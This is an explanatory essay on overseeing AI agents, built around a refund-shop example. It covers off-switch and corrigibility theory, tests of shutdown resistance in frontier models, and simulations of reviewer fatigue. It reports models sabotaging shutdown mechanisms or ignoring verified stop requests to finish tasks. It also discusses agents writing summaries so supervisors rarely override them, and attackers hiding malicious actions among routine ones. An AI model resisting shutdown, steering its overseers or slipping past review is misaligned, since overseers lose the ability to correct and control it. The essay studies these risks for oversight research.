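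The paper contains no new experiments, and its claims are unevenly supported. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people review less carefully as prompts accumulate. Long-term skill loss among people who oversee agents is plausible, but much of the cited evidence comes from other kinds of automation, self-reports and studies of chatbots. One early study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, which is weak evidence about whether a supervisor will spot a wrong refund. The full feedback loop remains a hypothesis, and developers could break it by checking approvals against independent evidence before training on them.

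One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a task they may not have followed. That explains why overseeing agents is harder, but it doesn't show that people can't learn to do it. Mitchell and colleagues partly accept a second objection, that better tools will solve the problem, but point out that people often don't read explanations closely and that an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. In simulations, explanations can also make people intervene more often, which helps only if they intervene in the right cases.

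The paper groups its remedies into six kinds. The shop examples and the assessments here are additions:

| Remedy | Example in the shop | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | The supervisor records her own decision before she sees the agent's | Research on AI advice suggests that this kind of friction reduces over-reliance, but users may dislike it |
| Better choice of decisions | She reviews 40 small credits together and sees large transfers one by one | Fewer prompts should reduce fatigue, but a large batch can also hide an error |
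| Monitoring the reviewer | The shop plants known errors and counts how many she catches | Measures her attention directly, but is a form of workplace surveillance |
| Training and practice | She handles some complaints without the agent every week | Follows from Bainbridge's argument, and experiments with temporary returns to manual control tested a short-term version |
| Breaks and rotation | Two people take turns reviewing | Fits the decline over long sessions, but Anthropic didn't test whether breaks reverse it |
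| Changes to the job | The reviewer has no target for the number of refunds approved | Removes a reason to approve everything, but the bail study suggests that motivation alone may not improve judgement |

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several of these measures. One advantage of breaks, rotation and planted errors is that they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own tiredness. Two of the monitoring ideas are new proposals. One tracks whether a reviewer still asks for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether the agent's writing style changes as the reviewer tires.

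Planted errors are probably the easiest remedy for a shop to try, but precise results take a long time. If the supervisor catches 16 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for her true detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. At one planted error a week, that rough estimate takes almost five months, and her attention may have changed by then. Planting several a day would be faster, but she might start looking for them and become more careful than usual.

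## Whether the agent has reason to accept being overridden

Even a supervisor who makes the right call in time can fail to stop an agent if the agent has a reason to keep going. Suppose the shop's agent has one fixed goal, to settle as many complaints as possible. If the supervisor stops it at noon, it settles none that afternoon, so a plan that prevents her from stopping it scores higher. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so an agent can have a reason to avoid being stopped without having a survival instinct.

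A stop control outside the model helps only as long as the agent can't get around it. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to build agents that have no reason to try.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, proposed making the agent uncertain about what the person wants. The agent tries to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know the value, U, that its planned action has for her. It has three options:

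- It can act without asking, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

Suppose she knows U and always chooses correctly. She allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting is worth whichever is larger, U or 0. The agent has to compare averages:

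E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average can't be less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is strictly better if the agent thinks U could be either positive or negative. The agent gains the same option value that the shop gained by waiting for the courier's report, except that the information now comes from the supervisor's decision.

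*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) repeats an example of Russell's in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If it asks, she approves 60% of the time, and the approved bookings are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so the assistant has a much weaker reason to ask.

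The argument works only if the agent treats an override as a sign that the action was bad. If the agent thinks the human presses the switch at random, it learns nothing from her decision and can do at least as well by choosing for itself.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. If the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability ε, whether the action is good or bad, deferring to her is worth

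0.9 × (1 − ε) × 10 + 0.1 × ε × (−20) = 9 − 11ε.

This is more than 7 only if ε is below 2/11, or about 18%. The supervisor who blocked a fifth of the genuine claims and missed a fifth of the false ones would have an error rate just over that limit. With these values, deferring to her is worth 6.8, so the agent would do slightly better by bypassing her.

The limit falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident:

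| Agent's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring | Highest error rate at which deferring is at least as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11ε | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1ε | 2% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 − 10.01ε | 0.2% |

The two kinds of mistake also affect the agent's reason to defer differently. In the first row, deferring to a supervisor who approves everything is worth 7, the same as acting, so the agent has no reason to bypass her. It does have a reason to bypass a supervisor who catches every bad action but blocks more than 22% of the good ones. An agent that reasons this way is therefore more likely to resist an overcautious supervisor than a careless one.

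Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that an agent should sometimes refuse to defer. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch, for example. But an overconfident agent could apply the same reasoning to a competent adult.

Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the agent was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but made it less useful to the person, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

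### Keeping interruptions out of what an agent learns

An agent can also learn to avoid interruptions without reasoning about them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting a box in a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and someone then shuts the robot down and brings it in. Each attempt to carry a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside, although its designers wanted it to carry boxes.

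Their remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's behaviour, not as part of the task. Whether this works depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward for taking action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target, where r is the reward just received, s′ the next situation and γ a discount on future rewards:

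- Q-learning uses r + γ max Q(s′, a′), which assumes that the robot will take the best available action next.
- Sarsa uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the robot actually takes next.

Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where its best action is to carry a box. Q-learning updates its estimate of going outside using the value of carrying the box, even if someone shuts the robot down at that point. Sarsa uses the value of the shutdown, so frequent interruptions lower its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong correct this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from the robot's own policy, its usual way of choosing, instead of the one the interruption forced. They prove that with Q-learning or the corrected Sarsa, the robot eventually behaves as if nobody will ever interrupt it again.

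The proof requires the robot to keep trying every action in every situation, which a button that always worked could prevent. The probability that the button works therefore starts below 100% and gradually approaches it. Few supervisors would accept a stop button that sometimes fails early on, when the robot is least reliable. It is also unclear whether the remedy extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly. Developers commonly use such methods to train language models.

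Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have chosen the right rewards, so the robot loses nothing by ignoring interruptions when it learns. In the off-switch game, by contrast, an override is evidence about what the person wants. If the supervisor stops the shop's agent because the courier is late, the agent shouldn't learn to avoid that courier's customers, but it should learn from being stopped for paying false claims. A designer would need some way to tell these cases apart, such as asking the supervisor to record her reason.

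### Corrigibility and the trouble with compensation

Obeying a stop order is only part of what people need from an agent. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it, and they set at least four requirements:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to change it or switch it off.
- It doesn't manipulate or deceive the people in charge.
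- It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, including in any new agents it creates.

They then look for a goal that would make an agent meet these requirements for a single shutdown button. The agent should do its normal work until someone presses the button, then shut down. It should not try to prevent or cause the press, and any agents it builds should obey the button too.

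A simple approach is to reward the agent for shutting down, but the reward is hard to set. Suppose normal work is worth 100 points, shutting down is worth 20, and there is a 10% chance that someone will press the shutdown button. The agent expects 92 points, so it would give up as much as 8 to make sure nobody presses it. If shutting down is worth 120 points, the agent expects 102 and would give up as much as 18 to make sure somebody does. It might even do harm so that people stop it.

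Setting the shutdown reward at exactly 100 removes both incentives, but only until the agent's prospects change. The proposed solution, called utility indifference, therefore adjusts the reward automatically. Let N be the value of normal work and S the value of shutting down. If someone presses the button, the agent receives S plus a correction

f = E[N, if nobody presses] − E[S, if somebody presses].

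On average, the agent then does equally well whether or not anyone presses the button, so it won't give up any points to change the chance of a press. It still shuts down when someone presses the button.

Soares and colleagues show that the correction creates two new problems. First, the agent has no reason to make its helpers stoppable. Suppose the shop's agent writes a program to clear a backlog, and adding a stop function would take a minute. The agent won't add one, because the correction makes up for any points it would lose by being unable to stop the program.

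Second, the agent can gain by arranging to be stopped whenever things go badly. Suppose it gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. Now suppose it builds a device that presses the button on tails. The button then goes unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected score from normal work, given that nobody presses, is 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 points on tails. The device therefore raises the agent's expected score from 5 to 10 without affecting the coin.

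Soares and colleagues found no goal that met all their conditions, and later researchers have tried changing the form of the agent's preferences. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes a proposal by Nayebi that provably satisfies criteria for corrigibility without requiring the agent to be uncertain about what people want. The proposal uses lexicographic preferences, which rank some goals strictly above others, so no amount of success at the task could make up for disobeying a stop order. Designers would still have to define disobedience correctly and get a real agent to follow the ranking.

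In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, the agent has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. For example, it prefers settling 50 complaints in a day to settling 40, but has no preference between running for one day and running for two. Conitzer, in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, considers the more unusual idea of making shutdown the agent's main goal. One risk is that the agent would cause trouble to get people to turn it off.

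### Objections to relying on uncertainty

Uncertainty about its goal gives an agent reason to accept being shut down only if that uncertainty covers the mistake its designers made. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that tries to maximize people's inner satisfaction but isn't sure what produces it. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

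*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a numerical example in which an agent has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function and doesn't know that such errors are possible. Half of these errors lead to a loss of 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. Gains in other cases can't make up for this, because no outcome is worth more than 2. Adding an off switch that the agent may choose to obey doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects to do well by continuing.

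If the programmers instead force the agent to shut down on command, the person can choose a safe option and stop the agent if it does something else. This is worth 0.9 on average. The protection disappears if the agent can avoid situations where the command works. Carey recommends making shutdown depend on one small, verified piece of software, so that it doesn't require the agent's whole model of human values to be correct. That seems right, for the same reason the shop sets its transfer limit in the payment system.

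An agent can also become certain as it learns. The supervisor needs the override for cases where that certainty is mistaken, but a wrongly confident agent makes the same calculation about whether to accept it as a rightly confident one. This problem remains even if, as one reply holds, an agent with good reasons to be certain will rarely need to be overridden.

The agent may also know things that the supervisor doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extend the game to this case and find that even an agent helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. For example, if the agent has read a courier's report that the supervisor hasn't seen, it may expect her to block a valid refund. Giving people more information never lowers the expected result for the person and agent together, but letting the two exchange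 a limited amount of information can make the agent defer less.

Neth points out that even an agent that asks may misunderstand the answer. In the hotel example with the range of −10 to 90, asking is worth 0.5 more than booking without asking, so booking without asking is better if the assistant mistakes yes for no, or no for yes, in more than about 1.2% of cases. Neth also notes that some agents wouldn't always value the answer. For example, an agent designed to give extra weight to worst cases may avoid information because it could be misleading.

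A person whom the agent can influence is harder to protect. The agent could obey every override but write its summaries so that the supervisor rarely sees a reason to use one. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that even sincere concern for human welfare wouldn't rule this out. An agent that wants everyone to do well has a reason not to harm people, but it can keep them from using a veto without harming anyone. Even if influencing the overseers made them somewhat worse off, they might be a handful of people among millions, so their loss would barely change total welfare.

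Clark's argument assumes that the agent regards its goal as settled and sees no chance that an override would correct a mistake. An agent that expects oversight to catch its errors has a reason to keep the overseers well informed. Clark identifies an incentive but doesn't show how strong it is. Letting the supervisor see the original complaint and photographs would also limit the agent's influence.

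### What tests of current models have found

Neth acknowledges that nothing in the design of today's language models obviously corresponds to maximizing expected value. Researchers therefore can't use the theory to predict how these models will respond to a stop request, and have to test them.

In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) ran more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Several models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Some did so in up to 97% of trials even when explicitly instructed not to. The rates varied widely with the model and the wording of the prompt. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, even though developers usually put standing rules there.

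Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied a similar setting in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025). Without advance instructions about shutdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of 1,000 runs. When the team told it beforehand to allow a shutdown, it complied in 84%. When they made clear that shutdown took priority over the task, it complied every time, even if they added that the shutdown would wipe the model and replace it. Given the same instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini each complied in all 500 runs. The team counted any other immediate response, even just looking at a file, as non-compliance, so the low figures don't measure sabotage.

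The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance better than a survival drive. Critics replied in the comments that an agent with a task can resist without a survival drive, because stopping would keep it from finishing. Both points fit the results. The models gave no sign of valuing survival for its own sake, but many put the task first when nobody had told them which instruction mattered more. The team doesn't claim that its wording would work elsewhere. In the original researchers' follow-up, clearer prompts reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it.

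A model may also have good reason to doubt a stop request, since an attacker could have written it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, therefore gave seven models a way to check whether a request came from the authorised operator. They inserted requests into recordings of software work and noted how the models responded. Across 63,000 tests, models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, where non-compliance was highest. The last column covers fake requests that the researchers had hidden in files or query results, with no way to check them:

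| Model | Didn't comply, with a check available | Didn't comply, with no check | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

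Without a check, the models that complied most with real stop requests were also the easiest to stop with fake ones. A shop could have the same problem if its agent obeyed every stop message, because a dishonest customer could send one. The check seems to help considerably, but the comparison is approximate because the runs without it tested fewer points in each task.

In recorded sessions with real developers, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request to stop was genuine. Models often said that the task came first or was nearly finished. Some of the non-compliance was probably due to misunderstanding, since in 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing. In the two sets of benchmark tasks, most non-compliant models just issued the next command, so a monitor that looked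 only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

These tests covered only software work. The researchers also blocked any further commands, so the tests recorded what a model tried to do next, not what a long-running agent would have done. Other AI models rated the benchmark transcripts as very likely to be tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. Biyani and colleagues add that they measured only what happens once a request arrives, so an agent that persuaded its supervisor never to send one would have counted as fully compliant.

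## How simulations measure the effects of override

The shutdown tests recorded how a model responds to one request. A shop also needs to know whether its combination of supervisor, agent and rules about who decides works better than another. It can't risk sending wrong refunds to thousands of real customers to find out, so it has to simulate at least part of the situation.

### Three ways to run a test

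The quickest test replaces both the supervisor and the agent with programs. The researcher sets how often the agent makes mistakes and how often the supervisor notices them, then simulates thousands of days of refunds in a few minutes. Because the program creates the mistakes, the researcher can tell exactly which refunds are wrong. This kind of test can show what follows from a set of assumptions, such as how much protection a ten-minute veto window gives if the supervisor checks her notices every ten minutes. The researcher needs other evidence to find out how often real supervisors check.

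Researchers often use a language model to play the person, hoping for more realistic behaviour. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic this is in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people and 31 models play customers in the same 165 customer-service tasks, always with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding in up to 77.8% of tasks.

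The simulated customers made the agent's job easier by giving more information at once and complaining less. As a customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people. A test that uses such customers will probably underestimate how often people override an agent. Telling one model to behave more like a real customer made some of its habits more realistic but made it less like people overall.

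Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, studied a decision closer to an override, whether to rely on an AI's answer or look it up. Even the best-matching model's rates differed from people's by 22.5 percentage points on average.

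Researchers can also put a real person in a simulation. The person gets distracted and misreads things as people do, and nobody is hurt if she misses an error. For *Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force*, Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues (2026) built a flight simulator in which participants fly the same mission unassisted, with an autopilot they can switch on, or with an AI that offers to take over. Participants in these experiments have nothing real at stake, and the experiments usually last an hour or a day, which is too short to measure the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

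Practice can also distort the results. Paul and colleagues list six flights per participant: one unassisted, one with autopilot and one with the AI, then the same three again. If participants flew them in that order, the flights with the AI came later on average than the others, and practice could explain part of any improvement. Varying the order between participants would reduce this effect.

A replay, like Waghmare and Sufi's, applies each new rule to the same actions from recorded runs, so even small differences between rules are visible. However, it cannot show what the agent or the person would have done after a pause.

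A replay also needs detailed records. Wang and Hu couldn't replay the original human study exactly because its released data included only average rates, not individual choices. A shop that may want to test a new rule later should record each proposal, who saw it and when, what that person did, and how the refund turned out.

### What to measure

Suppose the agent makes N decisions that the supervisor could override, and W of them are wrong. She overrides O decisions, of which O_W were wrong and O_R were right. The last column describes a day with 200 refunds, 10 of them wrong. She reviews 60 and overrides 12, of which 7 were wrong and 5 were right.

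| Measure | Definition | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | O / N | 12 / 200 = 6% |
| Missed overrides | (W − O_W) / W | 3 / 10 = 30% |
| Needless overrides | O_R / (N − W) | 5 / 190 = 2.6% |
| Time to intervene | Time the action stops − time the error begins | She notices a faulty batch after 4 minutes and the agent halts a minute later: 5 minutes |
| Recovery cost | Cost of undoing, compensating and redoing work | Staff take back two wrong credits at €5 each: €10 |
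| Irrevocable loss | Loss that remains after all recovery | One wrong bank transfer: €100 |
| Workload | Time spent reviewing / time available | 60 reviews of 2 minutes in an 8-hour day: 25% |
| Team score | Value of completed work − cost of asking − recovery cost − irrevocable loss | 185 × €10 − 60 × €2 − €10 − €100 = €1,620 |

Measuring missed and needless overrides requires a reliable way to tell which decisions were wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' study, an automatic check compared the final state of a database with the expected one. People judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successes, and a third of those that passed to be failures or only partial successes.

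People sometimes override an agent that hasn't made an error. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes people who stepped in because the agent was choosing a brand of toothpaste they didn't want, although they had never named a brand. Others took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they couldn't undo. An experiment should therefore record why people override as well as how often.

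Simulations should measure the time to intervene up to the point when the agent stops. Wang and colleagues found a failure of intervention in 42 lower-autonomy incidents, and in 25 of these the agent continued or escalated after the user objected. If the measurement had ended at the objection, these failures would have counted as quick interventions.

The average time to intervene can also mislead, because it leaves out errors the supervisor never notices. If she catches half the errors within a minute and misses the rest, her average is still under a minute. It's better to report the share of all errors that she stops in time. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) compared ways of displaying an agent's work by how quickly people found errors. People were faster with a new interface by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, but that estimate is imprecise because there were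 only 12 participants.

Review time doesn't measure how demanding the work is, so Paul and colleagues also used heart-rate and brain sensors and the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on mental demand, time pressure and other kinds of strain. It is usually better to report workload alongside the team score than to combine them, because a rule that saves €50 a day by exhausting the supervisor may not work for long.

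### Why a low override rate is hard to interpret

Let e be the agent's error rate, c the share of errors the supervisor catches, and f the share of right decisions she needlessly overrides. Her override rate is then

o = e × c + (1 − e) × f.

Suppose two shops use AI agents to decide refunds. In the first, the agent is wrong 2% of the time and its supervisor catches 90% of the errors. In the second, the agent is wrong 20% of the time and its supervisor catches 10% of the errors. Both supervisors also override 1% of correct decisions. The override rate is 2.8% in both shops, but out of 1,000 decisions, the supervisor misses 2 errors in the first shop and 180 in the second.

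A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at review times as well. If the supervisor approves as often as before but spends less time on each request, or stops spending extra time on complicated ones, her attention may be slipping. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. For example, a supervisor who knows that the shop times her reviews can wait before she clicks.

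Asking people whether they are paying attention may not help. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 12 people could describe times when they had checked an AI's work less carefully, but they often hadn't noticed it at the time. The main experiment gave 36 people a mix of correct results, obvious failures and results with hidden flaws. The hidden flaws matter most because an obvious failure tests only whether people notice a warning.

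Planted errors give the shop an estimate of c. If it also checks a sample of her overrides to estimate f, it can work out the agent's error rate:

e = (o − f) / (c − f).

With c at 90%, an override rate of 2.8% implies an error rate of 2%. With c at 10%, it implies 20%.

Planting errors to measure the effects of override works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors but only 29% of the smallest, so the overall figure depends on the mix of error sizes that the researchers chose.

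Real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested automated checks on answers that a model had drawn from a database. The checks withheld 70–100% of planted errors, depending on the kind of error, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced itself. If a supervisor has a similar gap, the shop will overestimate c and underestimate e. For example, suppose she overrides 5% of all refunds, including 1% of the correct ones. If she catches 80% of planted errors but only 44% of real ones, the shop would estimate the agent's error rate at about 5% when it is about 9%.

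People can also notice an error without acting on it. The experts in *EduPanel* revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and in 17% of cases without one. A shop's test should therefore count a planted error as caught only if the supervisor blocks the refund.

### A firefighting experiment with 72 people

In *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) tested how an agent's autonomy and its explanations affect the people who supervise it. Each of the 72 participants worked with two simulated firefighting robots, one after the other, to rescue people from burning offices. Each robot faced decisions such as whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. It either kept the decision or gave it to the participant, who could take over a decision the robot had kept or hand back one it had given. An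 override therefore changed who made the decision, but the team could still end up taking the same action.

The robots allocated each decision by estimating how morally sensitive the situation was, on a scale from 0 to 6. The researchers worked with the Rotterdam fire brigade to choose the relevant factors, and based the estimates on ratings by 54 other people. For sending in firefighters to rescue a victim, the formula was

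M = 6.47 − 0.050R − 1.91T − 0.48D.

R is the number of minutes until the building may collapse. T is 1 if the temperature is below a safety threshold and 0 if it is above. D is 1 if the victim is close to the source of the fire and 0 if not. If 40 minutes are left, the temperature is above the threshold and the victim is not close to the source, M is 4.47.

The less autonomous robot kept decisions with a sensitivity of up to 3.5, and the more autonomous one kept those up to 5.0. The researchers chose thresholds on either side of 4.2, the point at which the raters became uncomfortable with a robot deciding. If a decision had a sensitivity of M = 4.47, the less autonomous robot would give it to the participant and the more autonomous one would keep it. By the researchers' standard, the participant should then take the decision over from the more autonomous robot.

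The less autonomous robot gave participants 70.62% of the decisions and the more autonomous one gave them 18.58%, but only 52.78% of participants noticed a difference between the robots. User reports therefore can't replace an agent's log as a measure of its autonomy.

Of the 38 people who noticed, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and 5 had no preference. Participants also overrode the less autonomous robot's allocations less often and trusted it more on moral matters. Verhagen and colleagues conclude that people prefer more involvement. These results fit that conclusion, but the 22 were less than a third of all participants.

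When the more autonomous robot kept a decision with a sensitivity of 4.2 or more, participants took over the decision only 26.99% of the time on average, so they missed almost three-quarters of the overrides that the researchers' standard called for. But the standard is based on how comfortable people are with robots deciding, so a missed override isn't necessarily a wrong decision about the fire.

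Every participant saw the situation, the options and the estimated sensitivity. One group also saw how much each factor had contributed to the estimate, and another saw the possible good and bad consequences of each option. People who saw the consequences took over more decisions. With the more autonomous robot, the difference was largest above a sensitivity of 4.1, where the standard required an override. The overall association between explanation and behaviour was statistically significant but weak (Cramér's V of 0.086, where 1 would be a perfect association).

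Neither the robot's autonomy nor its explanations had a detectable effect on how many victims the teams rescued. All teams rescued at least 82% of the victims, and most rescued everyone, so the results could not differ much. The experiment shows that describing consequences makes people intervene more, but not that it helps teams rescue more victims.

### A control score built from minima

Verhagen and colleagues also combined five measures, each scaled from 0 to 1, into a score for "meaningful human control":

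- a: how well participants felt able to control the task, from a questionnaire
- b: how much they knew about the situation, from a quiz
- c: how well they understood the robot, from another quiz
- d: how often they intervened, or held back, as the standard required
- e: how morally responsible they felt, from a questionnaire

The score is the lowest of the five, min(a, b, c, d, e). Someone who scores 0.4 on one measure and 0.9 on the others gets 0.4, although the average is 0.8. Using the minimum is reasonable if control requires all five, since a person who understands everything but never intervenes isn't in control.

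The average control score was 46.90% with the more autonomous robot and 50.58% with the less autonomous one. The difference is statistically significant, but part of it may come from how the researchers defined d. The less autonomous robot never kept a decision above 3.5, so a participant who never intervened would get a perfect score for d. The same participant would miss every required override with the more autonomous robot. In line with this, d determined the control score in 1.37% of cases with the less autonomous robot and 18.92% with the more autonomous one.

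Understanding of the robot determined the control score most often, in 39.46% of cases. The quiz included questions such as which victim the robot had found in a particular office, so the control score was sometimes partly a test of memory. Each task had eight questions, so one answer changed c by 12.5 percentage points, more than three times the difference between the robots.

The lowest of several imprecise measurements also tends to be too low. If a participant's true value were 60% on all five measures, and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the score would average about 48%. The score can still be useful for comparing the robots, but readers shouldn't interpret a score of around 50% as half of full control. A shop that uses a composite score should also publish the separate measures.

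### A perfect blocking rate with random approvals

An experiment can also leave out human judgement. In an April 2026 test, *Harnessing Embodied Agents* simulated a robot that shared its workspace with people and requested medium- and high-risk actions. A random draw decided which requests received approval. An approval gate blocked every unapproved request, whereas all such requests went ahead without the gate.

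Suppose the robot makes 100 requests, 10 of which are dangerous, and each has an even chance of approval. On average, 50 requests are not approved, and the gate blocks them all, for a perfect blocking rate. But 45 of those are safe, and five dangerous requests are approved and go ahead. The blocking rate would be the same with a careful supervisor, because it measures only whether the gate blocks unapproved requests, not whether the right requests were approved.

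The researchers acknowledge this and leave human judgement to a later study. Their test is still worth running, because gates do fail. In Khan's tests of LangGraph, for example, one approval could trigger the same action several times. But before relying on the gate, a shop would also need to know how often the person who approves misses a needed override or makes a needless one.

Another result from the same simulation largely reflects an assumption built into it. The researchers set the probability that the monitor would notice a violation in each environment. Those settings implied a detection rate of about 60%, and the monitor detected 61.3% of violations. To address this possible circularity, they varied the probability from 0 to 1, and detection rose from zero to 96.4%. This shows how much a more sensitive monitor would help, but not how sensitive a real one would be.

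### A small simulation to build

A reader with basic programming skills could simulate the shop's refunds in an afternoon. One simple version works like this:

1. The agent handles 100 refunds a day. Each has a 10% chance of being wrong.
2. Each refund gets a risk score between 0 and 1. A right refund gets a random number, and a wrong one gets the highest of three random numbers, so wrong refunds tend to score higher.
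3. The supervisor reviews every refund that scores above a threshold, and the agent pays the rest.
4. The supervisor becomes less reliable as the day goes on. She never blocks a right refund.
5. Half the refunds are store credit and half are bank transfers. Staff later take back 80% of the wrong credits, at €5 each. Nobody can recover a wrong transfer.
6. Paying a genuine claim is worth €10, an unrecovered wrong refund costs €100, and a review costs €2.

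For the supervisor's reliability, the simulation can borrow a formula from Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*. The chance that she catches an error in her ℓth review of the day is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of reviews she can do before she starts to tire. If C is 25, she catches every error up to her 25th review, half at her 50th, and a fifth from her 65th onwards.

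Fixed levels of autonomy provide the baselines. Their average results per day are approximately:

| Rule | Reviews | Wrong refunds paid | Of these, never recovered | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review none | 0 | 10 | 6 | €280 |
| Review scores above 0.5 | 54 | 2.6 | 1.6 | €629 |
| Review all | 100 | 4.4 | 2.7 | €425 |

Reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about half, because the supervisor is already tired when many of the errors reach her. Turan found the same pattern in a replay of 125 coding actions that he had labelled and a program had scored for risk. With C at 25, a rule that sent 64% of actions to the reviewer let 42% of the risky ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. Turan points out that this result follows from his assumption about fatigue, which he didn't measure in real people.

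He also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. Under a strict rule that sent 88% of routine actions for review, the malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 routine ones. Under a rule that sent only 26% for review, it never got through until there were about 100 routine actions. The shop could test this by having a dishonest customer submit dozens of ordinary complaints before a false one.

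### Checking the assumptions

The result in the table assumes that the supervisor tires and that the risk score is better than chance. If the supervisor never tires, reviewing everything stops every error. If the risk score is no better than chance, reviewing everything also lets the fewest errors through, because even a tired supervisor catches some of them and the score doesn't help identify which refunds to skip. The shop should therefore test both assumptions before it uses the simulation to justify fewer reviews.

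Other assumptions change the numbers but not which rule does better. If the supervisor catches only 44% of errors even when fresh, as the experts in *EduPanel* did, and her catch rate falls in the same proportion as she tires, the shop pays about 6.8 wrong refunds a day when she reviews half and 7.6 when she reviews all. Neither rule gives much protection in this case.

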